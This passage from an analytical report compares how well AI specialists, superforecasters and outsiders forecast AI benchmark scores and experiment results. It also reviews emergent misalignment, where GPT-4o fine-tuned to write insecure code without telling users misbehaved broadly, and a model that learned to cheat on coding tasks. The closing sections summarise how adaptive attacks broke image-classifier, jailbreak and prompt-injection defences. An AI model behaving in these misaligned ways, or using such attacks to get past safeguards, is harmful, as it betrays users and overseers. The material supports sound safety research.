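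Many of those forecasts run to 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own domain were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

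The two groups tied overall but differed on particular questions. The tournament's AI questions covered three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Another question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
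|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the actual outcome: MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 (actual: $7.50 per kg) | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Median forecast for CO₂ captured from the air in 2024 (actual: 0.01 million tonnes) | 0.60 | 0.32 |

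Both groups did badly on AI. If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the probabilities in the table would have given the experts a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. All four outcomes also depend heavily on general progress in language models, so the experts' lead is closer to one success than to four independent ones.

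Experts may expect more progress than superforecasters whatever the technology. That would fit the whole table, since it would have helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen and carbon capture. If so, their better AI forecasts reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to suit a period of rapid progress. Experts also allowed for faster growth in spending on AI training. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives a range for yearly growth that reaches 19.5% for experts and 11% for superforecasters. Both ranges were far below the 34% to 91% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated.

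The climate half of this explanation is weak because it's unclear who made the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the climate medians to "domain experts", a phrase it also uses for all the experts in the tournament. If only the climate experts made these forecasts, the medians come from about nine people, and one or two of them could have shifted the result. If all the experts did, most of them didn't specialize in climate technology, so their optimism wasn't about their own field.

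Specialists and superforecasters differed in their social ties as well as their knowledge. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These ties could explain some of the gap on AI. Other surveys have similar problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents to one such survey as mostly junior people who expected powerful AI fairly soon.

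Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. So the tournament can't settle whether the specialists or the superforecasters are right about the dangers of AI, and a good record on benchmarks is little reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2100.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021, a year before the XPT, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group created the MATH benchmark, started a similar contest. Steinhardt recruited forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

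The forecasters greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57% and the result was about 68%. The size of the mathematics error was partly luck, because the record score came out on the date the forecasts were for.

The forecasters were too optimistic about adversarial robustness. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often an image classifier still gives the right answer after an attacker has made small changes to the image. They predicted 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%. The error was small compared with the one on mathematics, but adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only one of the four benchmarks from an alignment subfield. The result shows that practised forecasters from outside the subfield can also expect too much of defences. The contest had no separate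 group of robustness researchers, who might have expected even more.

Steinhardt suspected at the time that the typical machine learning researcher would have predicted progress on MATH less accurately than the contest's forecasters. The evidence was mostly informal, such as a comment that the benchmark was pointless because models were so far from solving it. A year later, Steinhardt compared written forecasts, and the AI experts in the XPT looked better than the superforecasters. Steinhardt thought that some of the change came from asking for formal forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy, instead of relying on informal opinions. A funder who wants a specialist's best judgement should probably ask for a written, numerical forecast.

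XPT participants had forecast scores for 2024, which were still unknown, so Steinhardt used the latest forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as a stand-in. Each group had given a score that it thought the result had only a 5% chance of exceeding.

| Chance of exceeding that score, according to Metaculus | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 15% | 25% |
| MMLU | 30% | 50% |

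Both groups appeared overconfident, the superforecasters more so, even though the AI experts had given narrower ranges from the median to that upper limit. The experts did better because their medians were higher and closer to the Metaculus forecasts at the time of the comparison. In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, the effects of narrower ranges and better centring nearly offset each other, whereas in Steinhardt's comparison better centring had the larger effect.

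The AI experts may also have heard sooner about Minerva, a model that raised the MATH record from 7% to 50% during the tournament. In the first stage, the superforecasters had put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024, and they raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage. Keeping up with the news is an advantage of being a specialist, but it is different from judging the evidence better.

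Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 did well, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of the predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th. For 2024, Steinhardt's median for MATH was close to that of the XPT's AI experts, but the upper limit was higher, at 97.5% instead of 95%. Steinhardt attributed this to practice with calibration. Two results can't establish that anyone is well calibrated, but they do show that a specialist can expect rapid progress in their own field and still allow for enough uncertainty.

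### Newer forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected less AI progress than experts did. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. In spring 2026, it asked about the time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

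The superforecasters had also changed their minds more since summer 2025. Their forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 had risen 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts. The experts' greater optimism in 2022 was therefore not a fixed difference between the two kinds of forecaster. Superforecasters may have been slower to expect rapid progress in AI, but they raised their forecasts once it happened.

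One of the panel's forecasts can already be partly checked. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth both groups had expected over eight months arrived within three weeks. With more than seven months of the year left, both medians looked likely to be too low. They were also so close that the final result will hardly show which group forecast better.

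### Benchmark scores and research findings

Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still be poor at judging whether findings hold up. A benchmark record is the best result from many attempts. If 20 teams each have an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But a single successful attack refutes a claim that a defence stops attacks, so with 20 attackers at the same odds, the claim has only a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of surviving.

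Optimism about AI progress doesn't have to mean optimism about safety findings. An expert who predicted high MATH scores because they thought clever people would find a way should also expect clever attackers to find a way past a new defence. Many published defences have failed like this. A specialist who believes that methods in their own field usually work would instead expect the defence to hold. We can't tell from benchmark forecasts which of these beliefs an optimistic expert holds.

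Forecasters also have more evidence when predicting benchmark scores, because they can extend the trend in past scores. In the XPT, a simple rule that did this was hard to beat. A new steering result has no such history, and the nearest equivalent, the share of similar results that held up, is mostly unknown.

Attachment to one's own work probably also matters less for benchmarks. An interpretability researcher who gives a steering result a 30% chance of holding up may be admitting both that a colleague's paper is wrong and that years of research led nowhere, whereas an AI expert who gives a low forecast for MATH is admitting neither. If specialists' overconfidence comes from such attachment, most of these tournaments wouldn't detect it. Forecasts of a planned experiment, such as a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices, come closer to the judgement a funder needs, because the forecaster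 must predict one particular result instead of the best of many.

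## Forecasts of AI and AI safety experiments

In four cases, researchers asked people to forecast the result of a particular AI experiment before they saw it. Some of the experiments concern alignment, and others concern what AI systems help people do. The forecasters differed a lot from case to case, and two of the cases included nobody from outside the field.

| What people forecast | Forecasters closest to the topic | Outsiders |
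|---|---|---|
| Which of two AI research ideas works better | 25 AI researchers, 17 of whom had published on the topic | None |
| How many novices succeed in a biology laboratory, with and without AI | 17 virologists and 30 biosecurity experts | 30 superforecasters |
| How much AI tools speed up programmers | 54 machine learning experts, and the 16 programmers themselves | 34 economists |
| Whether training a model on one bad habit makes it misbehave generally | AI researchers | None |

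### Choosing between two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether researchers can tell which of two methods will work better. They took pairs of methods that a conference paper had compared, such as two ways to jailbreak a chatbot, and described them without the results. The right answer was the method that had won on more benchmarks. The comparison with people used 45 pairs from five topics: alignment, reasoning, agents, long texts and efficient models. Five researchers judged the pairs on each topic, spending about nine minutes per pair. Those who had not published on their topic had read widely in it.

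The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as guessing. With so few pairs, the researchers' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, so they may have had some skill. Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact, and these five were right 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce a higher figure, since the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would get about 6.2 right on average, or 69%.

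The researchers' agreement with one another is not much evidence of shared knowledge either. On average, each one agreed with the majority vote 75% of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with the majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward it.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it access to older papers. The resulting forecasting system was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs but only 64.4% of the 45 that the researchers judged. Those 45 were harder than most, so the researchers would probably have done better on a typical pair too.

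Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing, even when it could look up papers. It improved after training on thousands of past comparisons and their results. Few researchers get this kind of practice. They see how their own experiments turn out but rarely record a guess about someone else's and check it, so they lack the fast, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition. Researchers also often wrongly expected mathematically complex methods to beat simpler ones, a mistake the fine-tuned system avoided. An alignment specialist could likewise overrate an elegant new defence.

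The study can't show whether the researchers were overconfident, because they picked a winner from each pair of methods without giving a probability. Both methods in a pair came from the same topic, so the study also couldn't detect whether a researcher overrates alignment research in general. The correct answers came from the papers themselves, whose authors usually want their own method to win and may have tuned it more carefully than its rival. A specialist who rightly distrusted a published comparison would have been marked wrong.

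Later work has concentrated on improving the models. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. A small model fine-tuned on most of these pairs scored 77.1% on the rest, while GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right method in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Under the same rule, their best model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs.

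These scores may overstate how well the model would predict new research, because the training and test pairs came from the same years. On recent leaderboards in other areas, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, the best fine-tuned version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Mule and colleagues did not test human forecasters, so their study provides no evidence on whether specialists forecast better than outsiders.

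### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI developers and governments worry that language models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The nonprofit Active Site tested part of this concern in a trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a relatively safe virus, with a full laboratory but hardly any instructions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people with language models and five without them completed all three core tasks.

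The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts before the results were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts.

| Share of novices who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
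| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off. Few studies have compared specialists with practised forecasters on the result of a planned AI experiment, so this one deserves some weight, but the groups were small and opinions within them varied a lot. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The clearest was between the virologists and everyone else in forecasts for the group with language models (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters at random, the three groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time, so there is a fair chance that another sample would have ranked them differently.

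A broader score gives somewhat stronger evidence that the virologists forecast less well. Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 forecasters on 12 questions with known answers, using a score that rewards accurate and narrow ranges. The top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If all the forecasters had been equally good, the top 15 would have included no virologists only about 1.5% of the time.

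The virologists' main error was about novices, not about AI. They expected 30% of people with only the internet to succeed, more than four times the actual rate. The ratio of their two medians implies that language models would raise the success rate by about a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The true effect is uncertain because so few people finished. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that language models raised success on the core sequence by 32%, with a plausible range from a 31% decrease to a 135% increase. So the virologists may have been the better judges of how much AI helps in relative terms. (The ratio of two medians can differ from what a typical virologist had in mind, so this is only a rough comparison.)

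Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard the work was when they were learning it. Alignment specialists could make a similar mistake about replications. Someone who has trained a hundred steering vectors may expect another group to get the method working right away, and so overestimate the chance that a replication will succeed, even if the original finding is true.

Every group of forecasters, including the superforecasters, overestimated the success rate with language models. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the underlying rate is probably between about 1% and 13%, and even the superforecasters' median of 16% looks too high. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better on the full set of tasks. On individual tasks, the group with language models usually did better. For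 example, 69% of that group grew cells, compared with 55% of the other group.

The forecasters had some reason to expect more. An author of the trial, writing for METR, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a separate study, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without them. The forecasters may have expected too much of this advantage to carry over to laboratory work. People who judge alignment findings face the same problem when researchers test a method on a benchmark and claim that it will work in practice.

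### AI tools for programmers

In 2025, METR ran a trial of AI coding tools with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. METR also asked economists and machine learning experts to forecast the overall effect, and offered them up to $50 or $100 each for an accurate answer (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

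| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' average forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' average forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

All three groups got even the direction of the effect wrong. The economists overrated the AI tools as much as the machine learning experts did, even though the tools came from the experts' own field. Both groups may have relied on the same earlier research. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI sped up coding by 56% and 21% on artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. If both groups picked up their error from the same papers, a funder would not have avoided it by asking economists as well as AI experts.

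The economists were outsiders to AI, but METR did not ask any superforecasters to take part. The trial therefore can't show whether people with a record of accurate forecasts would have been more sceptical, as they were about the biology trial.

The programmers came closest of the three groups, and they had some ability to distinguish between tasks. Their time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. AI slowed them down less on tasks where they had expected it to help more, and it did not slow them down at all on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time. But their forecasts were far too favourable to AI overall. Someone who knew about this bias could have subtracted it and still used their forecasts to decide which tasks to give to AI.

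Doing the tasks did little to correct the programmers' opinion, and afterwards they still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. Each programmer did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. An RLHF researcher who trains one model with a new method and never trains a comparison model has the same problem.

The measured slowdown may not hold up for newer tools. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the original data do not rule out a very small slowdown. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

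METR considers even these estimates unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more programmers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup was likely larger.

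AI systems have improved a great deal since early 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A machine learning expert who forecast a 38% time saving was badly wrong about the tools of early 2025, but might be right about today's. Anyone who scores forecasts of AI findings therefore has to fix the date and the model in advance. Otherwise, a forecaster who was wrong can always claim that the prediction was just early.

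METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI tools had changed their work, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. Among the subgroups studied, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suggests that they remembered the gap between perceived and measured productivity in its first trial. Nobody measured the respondents' actual productivity, so the staff could have been too cautious. But if METR is right about the reason, showing specialists a few failed forecasts might be an easy way to make them less optimistic.

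### The surprise of emergent misalignment

One forecast did concern a central question in alignment, which is how far a bad behavior spreads once a model learns it. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user. The model then began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes praising Nazis or giving dangerous advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the team removed the security holes from the training data.

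The team also asked other researchers what they would expect, without revealing the result. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the experts in this pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about follow-up experiments, reports that the experts found the effect highly unexpected. Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, describes the evidence more modestly as "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

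Without the survey, it would be hard to know whether the result had surprised anyone. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post about the discovery, describes people on Twitter who said afterwards that they had expected it, and Evans could cite the survey in reply. But the survey covered only researchers, so it can't show that specialists understand AI training less well than outsiders do. Superforecasters might have been just as surprised.

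The experiment is also weak evidence that experts usually forecast badly, because of how it was chosen. Suppose researchers run 100 experiments, experts give each a 10% chance of a startling result, and ten results are startling. The experts are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score is 0.09 (lower is better). Now suppose the researchers publish the forecasts for all ten startling results but for only ten of the other 90. Half of the 20 published experiments had startling results, so the experts' Brier score on them is 0.41, much worse than if they had always said 50%.

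Evans's team ran its survey after getting a surprising result, and probably wouldn't have run it if the fine-tuned model had behaved well outside coding. The biology trial is less prone to this selection for surprising results, because its organisers asked for forecasts before they had the result. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which supplied the 100 projects that DellaVigna and Vivalt studied, goes further by collecting forecasts for many upcoming studies, whether or not their results turn out to be interesting.

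Adding outsiders to a survey like this one would still leave some of the bias. People usually call a result surprising because researchers in the field did not expect it, so choosing surprising results means choosing cases where specialists were wrong. Outsiders who make different errors would look more accurate than specialists on those cases, even if they were no more accurate on average.

### How large is the effect?

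The experts may have been less wrong than they first appeared, because researchers disagree about how large and how general emergent misalignment is. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argued that the original evidence was weak. By the commenter's account, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on questions the team had selected, but only 5.7% of the time on preregistered questions. A version of GPT-4o trained to accept harmful requests did so at almost the same rate, 5.2%.

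Other teams have found that the effect depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both very large. Stopping training earlier usually prevented the effect while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the intended task. Evans likewise says the insecure code had much less effect on weaker models, perhaps because they did not understand why hiding a security hole from a user is wrong.

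The details of the training data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but the researchers later traced most of this effect to the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. They reproduced emergent misalignment but concluded that it is much more brittle than earlier work had implied.

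There is good evidence on the other side. Soligo and colleagues built new training sets that produced the effect more consistently than the original insecure code did. They also found that models learned general misbehaviour more easily and more stably than misbehaviour confined to one subject, which would help explain why the effect appears. Evans adds that some of the later training sets also work on weaker models, and that researchers at Anthropic got a similar effect in a more realistic setting, where a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that varied a model's initial training data and found the effect under all four conditions.

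Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the usual single misalignment rate captures the broad size of the effect reasonably well. But the rate depends on the test questions, which judge grades the answers, and how bad an answer must be to count as misaligned. Two models with similar rates can also misbehave in quite different ways.

On balance, the effect is real but less general than the first headlines suggested, which makes the survey hard to score. If an expert had put the chance of broad misbehaviour at 15%, that would look like a poor forecast for GPT-4o. But it would be almost exactly right for an open model picked at random from the 12 in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, since two of them (17%) showed the effect. The experts were surprised that the effect existed, and a fair test would also have asked them how many other models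 would show it.

### A comparison of alignment specialists with outsiders

No published study appears to have collected forecasts of the same alignment results from both alignment specialists and outsiders. The survey on emergent misalignment covered an alignment result but included no outsiders. The biology trial had suitable outsiders, but its specialists were experts on viruses and biosecurity who were not judging their own field's methods.

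Part of the missing comparison needs no replications. Suppose specialists give a set of steering findings an average 75% chance of holding up, and superforecasters give the same findings 60%. The specialists are then 15 points more optimistic, however many of the findings hold up. A survey could measure this gap cheaply and within weeks.

Replications are still needed to show which group is closer to the truth. If 80% of the findings held up, both groups would have been too pessimistic, but the specialists would have been better calibrated. With 45 findings, the number of pairs that Wen and colleagues gave their researchers, the measured share would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, just about enough to distinguish 60% from 75%. Testing whether specialists are less accurate about their own subfield than about others would require more findings because each subfield needs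 its own sample.

Teams planning an experiment could collect forecasts with little extra money or work. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, whereas the forecasts came from surveys of 77 people. A team about to replicate a well-known interpretability result could first ask ten interpretability researchers, ten RLHF researchers and ten superforecasters how likely it is to replicate. The team would need to publish the forecasts even if everyone had expected the result.

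For further comparison, a fine-tuned model could forecast the same results. It has no career at stake in the subfield, and researchers could train it only on papers from before a fixed date. But it would learn from published outcomes, so if the papers in a subfield are too optimistic, the model's forecasts will probably be too optimistic as well.

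## Adversarial robustness: defences that were later broken

Where forecasts are missing, past failures can supply some of the evidence. Those in adversarial robustness are well documented. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed peer review at leading conferences. This record is weaker evidence that specialists trust their own field too much than it first appears, because a list of failures leaves out several relevant facts.

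### How to read a reversal

When a claim is overturned, it helps to know who made it, who overturned it, who had doubted it in writing beforehand, and how many comparable claims survived. If other specialists overturned it, the subfield included people who could find the mistake. Without the number of surviving claims, we can't tell whether ten failures are most of the claims made or a small fraction of them.

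When a defence is broken, we learn that its authors were wrong. To tell whether specialists were more wrong than outsiders, we also need to know what outsiders thought at the time. Suppose a defence's ten authors gave it a 90% chance of holding up, 90 other specialists gave it 40%, and outsiders who read the abstract gave it 60%. The average across all 100 specialists was 45%. If the defence then failed, the outsiders were more overconfident than the specialists as a group, even though the authors were the most overconfident of all.

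### Defences for image classifiers

Most of the early record concerns image classifiers, which are programs that label images. An attacker changes a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, but the classifier mislabels it, for example by mistaking a truck for a frog. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly whatever small change the attacker makes.

Nobody can compute exactly how many images a large model would still classify correctly under the strongest possible attack, so researchers attack the model and count the images it gets right. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that this count is only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images. A careless test therefore makes a defence look too strong and almost never too weak, so even researchers with no attachment to their results would publish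 figures that are too high on average.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for spotting doctored images. The methods came from the first seven papers on the subject and weren't chosen for being weak. Six did much worse than their authors believed, even against a generic attack that ignored the detector. Against attacks designed for each detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of the doctored images from an attacker who didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more than without the detector.

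A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Its attacks broke six completely and one partly, but did not break the other two. The paper left out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to resist only attackers without full access to the model. The share broken at least partly was therefore seven of nine, or seven of twelve if all three omitted defences would have withstood attack.

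The seven defences shared a weakness. Attack programs usually alter an image step by step, using the gradient to find the small changes that most increase the classifier's error. These defences made the gradient useless, which stopped standard attacks, but images that could fool the classifier still existed. Specialists had already warned in print that hiding the gradient was an incomplete defence.

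Some of the original papers contained warning signs too. One team dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues then used such an attack to cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another team reported 80% robust accuracy against attackers with full knowledge of the model, but attackers with less knowledge got it down to 67%. Attackers with full knowledge should never do worse, since they can ignore the extra information. The full-knowledge attack evidently wasn't working properly, and Athalye and colleagues brought the figure down to 30%. A careful machine learning researcher from another subfield could probably have noticed the discrepancy.

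By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the defence in question. Almost none had done so in 2017, and about a third had in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether defences evaluated this way could still be broken. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and reported on every one. They broke all thirteen. The teams behind twelve of the defences confirmed the result, and the other team did not reply.

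Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Many of the original authors had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without properly adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen for variety, and many published defences are small variations on one idea that has held up well, so the sample doesn't show what share of published defences is breakable. Had it been random, we could be fairly confident that the share was at least 75%.

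### What survived

Adversarial training, in which researchers attack a model during training and teach it to label the doctored images correctly, was one of the two defences that survived in 2018. The other, a closely related method, had a claimed robust accuracy of only 16% because it had already been tested against a strong attack.

The best count of defences that held up under re-testing comes from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs without adjustment, and used it on 49 models from recent defence papers, testing models with built-in randomness separately. All but one of the 49 scored lower than published, but the median loss was only about four percentage points. Thirteen models lost more than ten points, and eight of those lost more than thirty.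 The best-known adversarially trained model dropped from 47% to 44%.

Nearly all the published figures were too high, though most only slightly. Even this count probably makes the defences look better than they were. Some authors did not supply their models, and many of the 36 defences that lost ten points or less were variations on adversarial training rather than independent ideas. AutoAttack also misses some weaknesses, and Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defences that it had only partly broken.

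Certified defences survive because they come with a proof that no change below a stated size can fool the model on a given share of images. That share is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under such changes, so no later attack can overturn it unless the proof is wrong. One model for handwritten digits had a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. On harder images, certified defences in 2020 still protected less well than adversarial training appeared to.

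Standard test suites made it much harder to publish an inflated figure unnoticed. *RobustBench* is a public leaderboard whose organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the authors' numbers. They exclude types of defence that tend to block standard attacks without making the model safer, and flag results that look unreliable. One flagged model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and a simple further attack lowered it to 7.4%.

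The leaderboard covered more than 120 models in its early years, and variants of adversarial training took the top places. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes the leaderboard as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and finds that the most robust models remain substantially less accurate on ordinary images, although the gap has narrowed.

Most published defences have never been strongly tested. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that appeared to propose defences against doctored images. They narrowed these to 211 clearly different defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46 papers. By then, researchers had shown that more than thirty published defences were ineffective. The failure rate would be about 2% (thirty out of 1,652) only if every untested defence counted as a success.

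### Language models

Defences for language models mostly address jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or web page. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against one or the other. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 71% of the time against one of the more resistant ones. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.

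The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attack prompts, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than testing practice in image classification a decade earlier. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who together beat every defence they were given. On a subset of the contest's tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

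The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests had plenty of computing power and sometimes detailed knowledge of the defence. Some of these defences could still help a company that only wants to stop casual misuse, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attackers. But the stronger claim, that the defences stop a determined attacker, failed.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues broke all eight prompt injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI agent attacked nine defence set-ups more than 20,000 times, trying to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.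 Checking for a known secret is a much narrower job than recognising every harmful answer, so this success may not carry over to jailbreaks.

Some newer defences restrict what an AI agent can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for these defences and leaves open whether they will withstand attacks or the field is repeating its mistake.

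| | Claims tested | Broken or much weaker | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection methods, 2017 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Defences from one conference, 2018 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Defences chosen for variety, 2020 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Models tested with AutoAttack, 2020 (failure = loss of more than 10 points) | 49 | 13 | 36 |
| Language model defences, 2025 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The rows overlap a little and use different standards, so adding them up would be misleading. The choice of base rate also makes a large difference to a forecaster's score. A forecaster using the first three rows would have given each of the twelve language model defences about a 6% chance of holding up, for a Brier score below 0.01. Using the AutoAttack row would have raised that chance to 73% and the score to 0.54, which is much worse than always saying 50%.

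The pessimistic base rate was the better choice because most of the language model defences, like the earlier failures, were new ideas that had been poorly tested, rather than refinements of a method that had survived years of attacks. An experienced forecaster might well need a robustness specialist to point that out.

### Builders and testers

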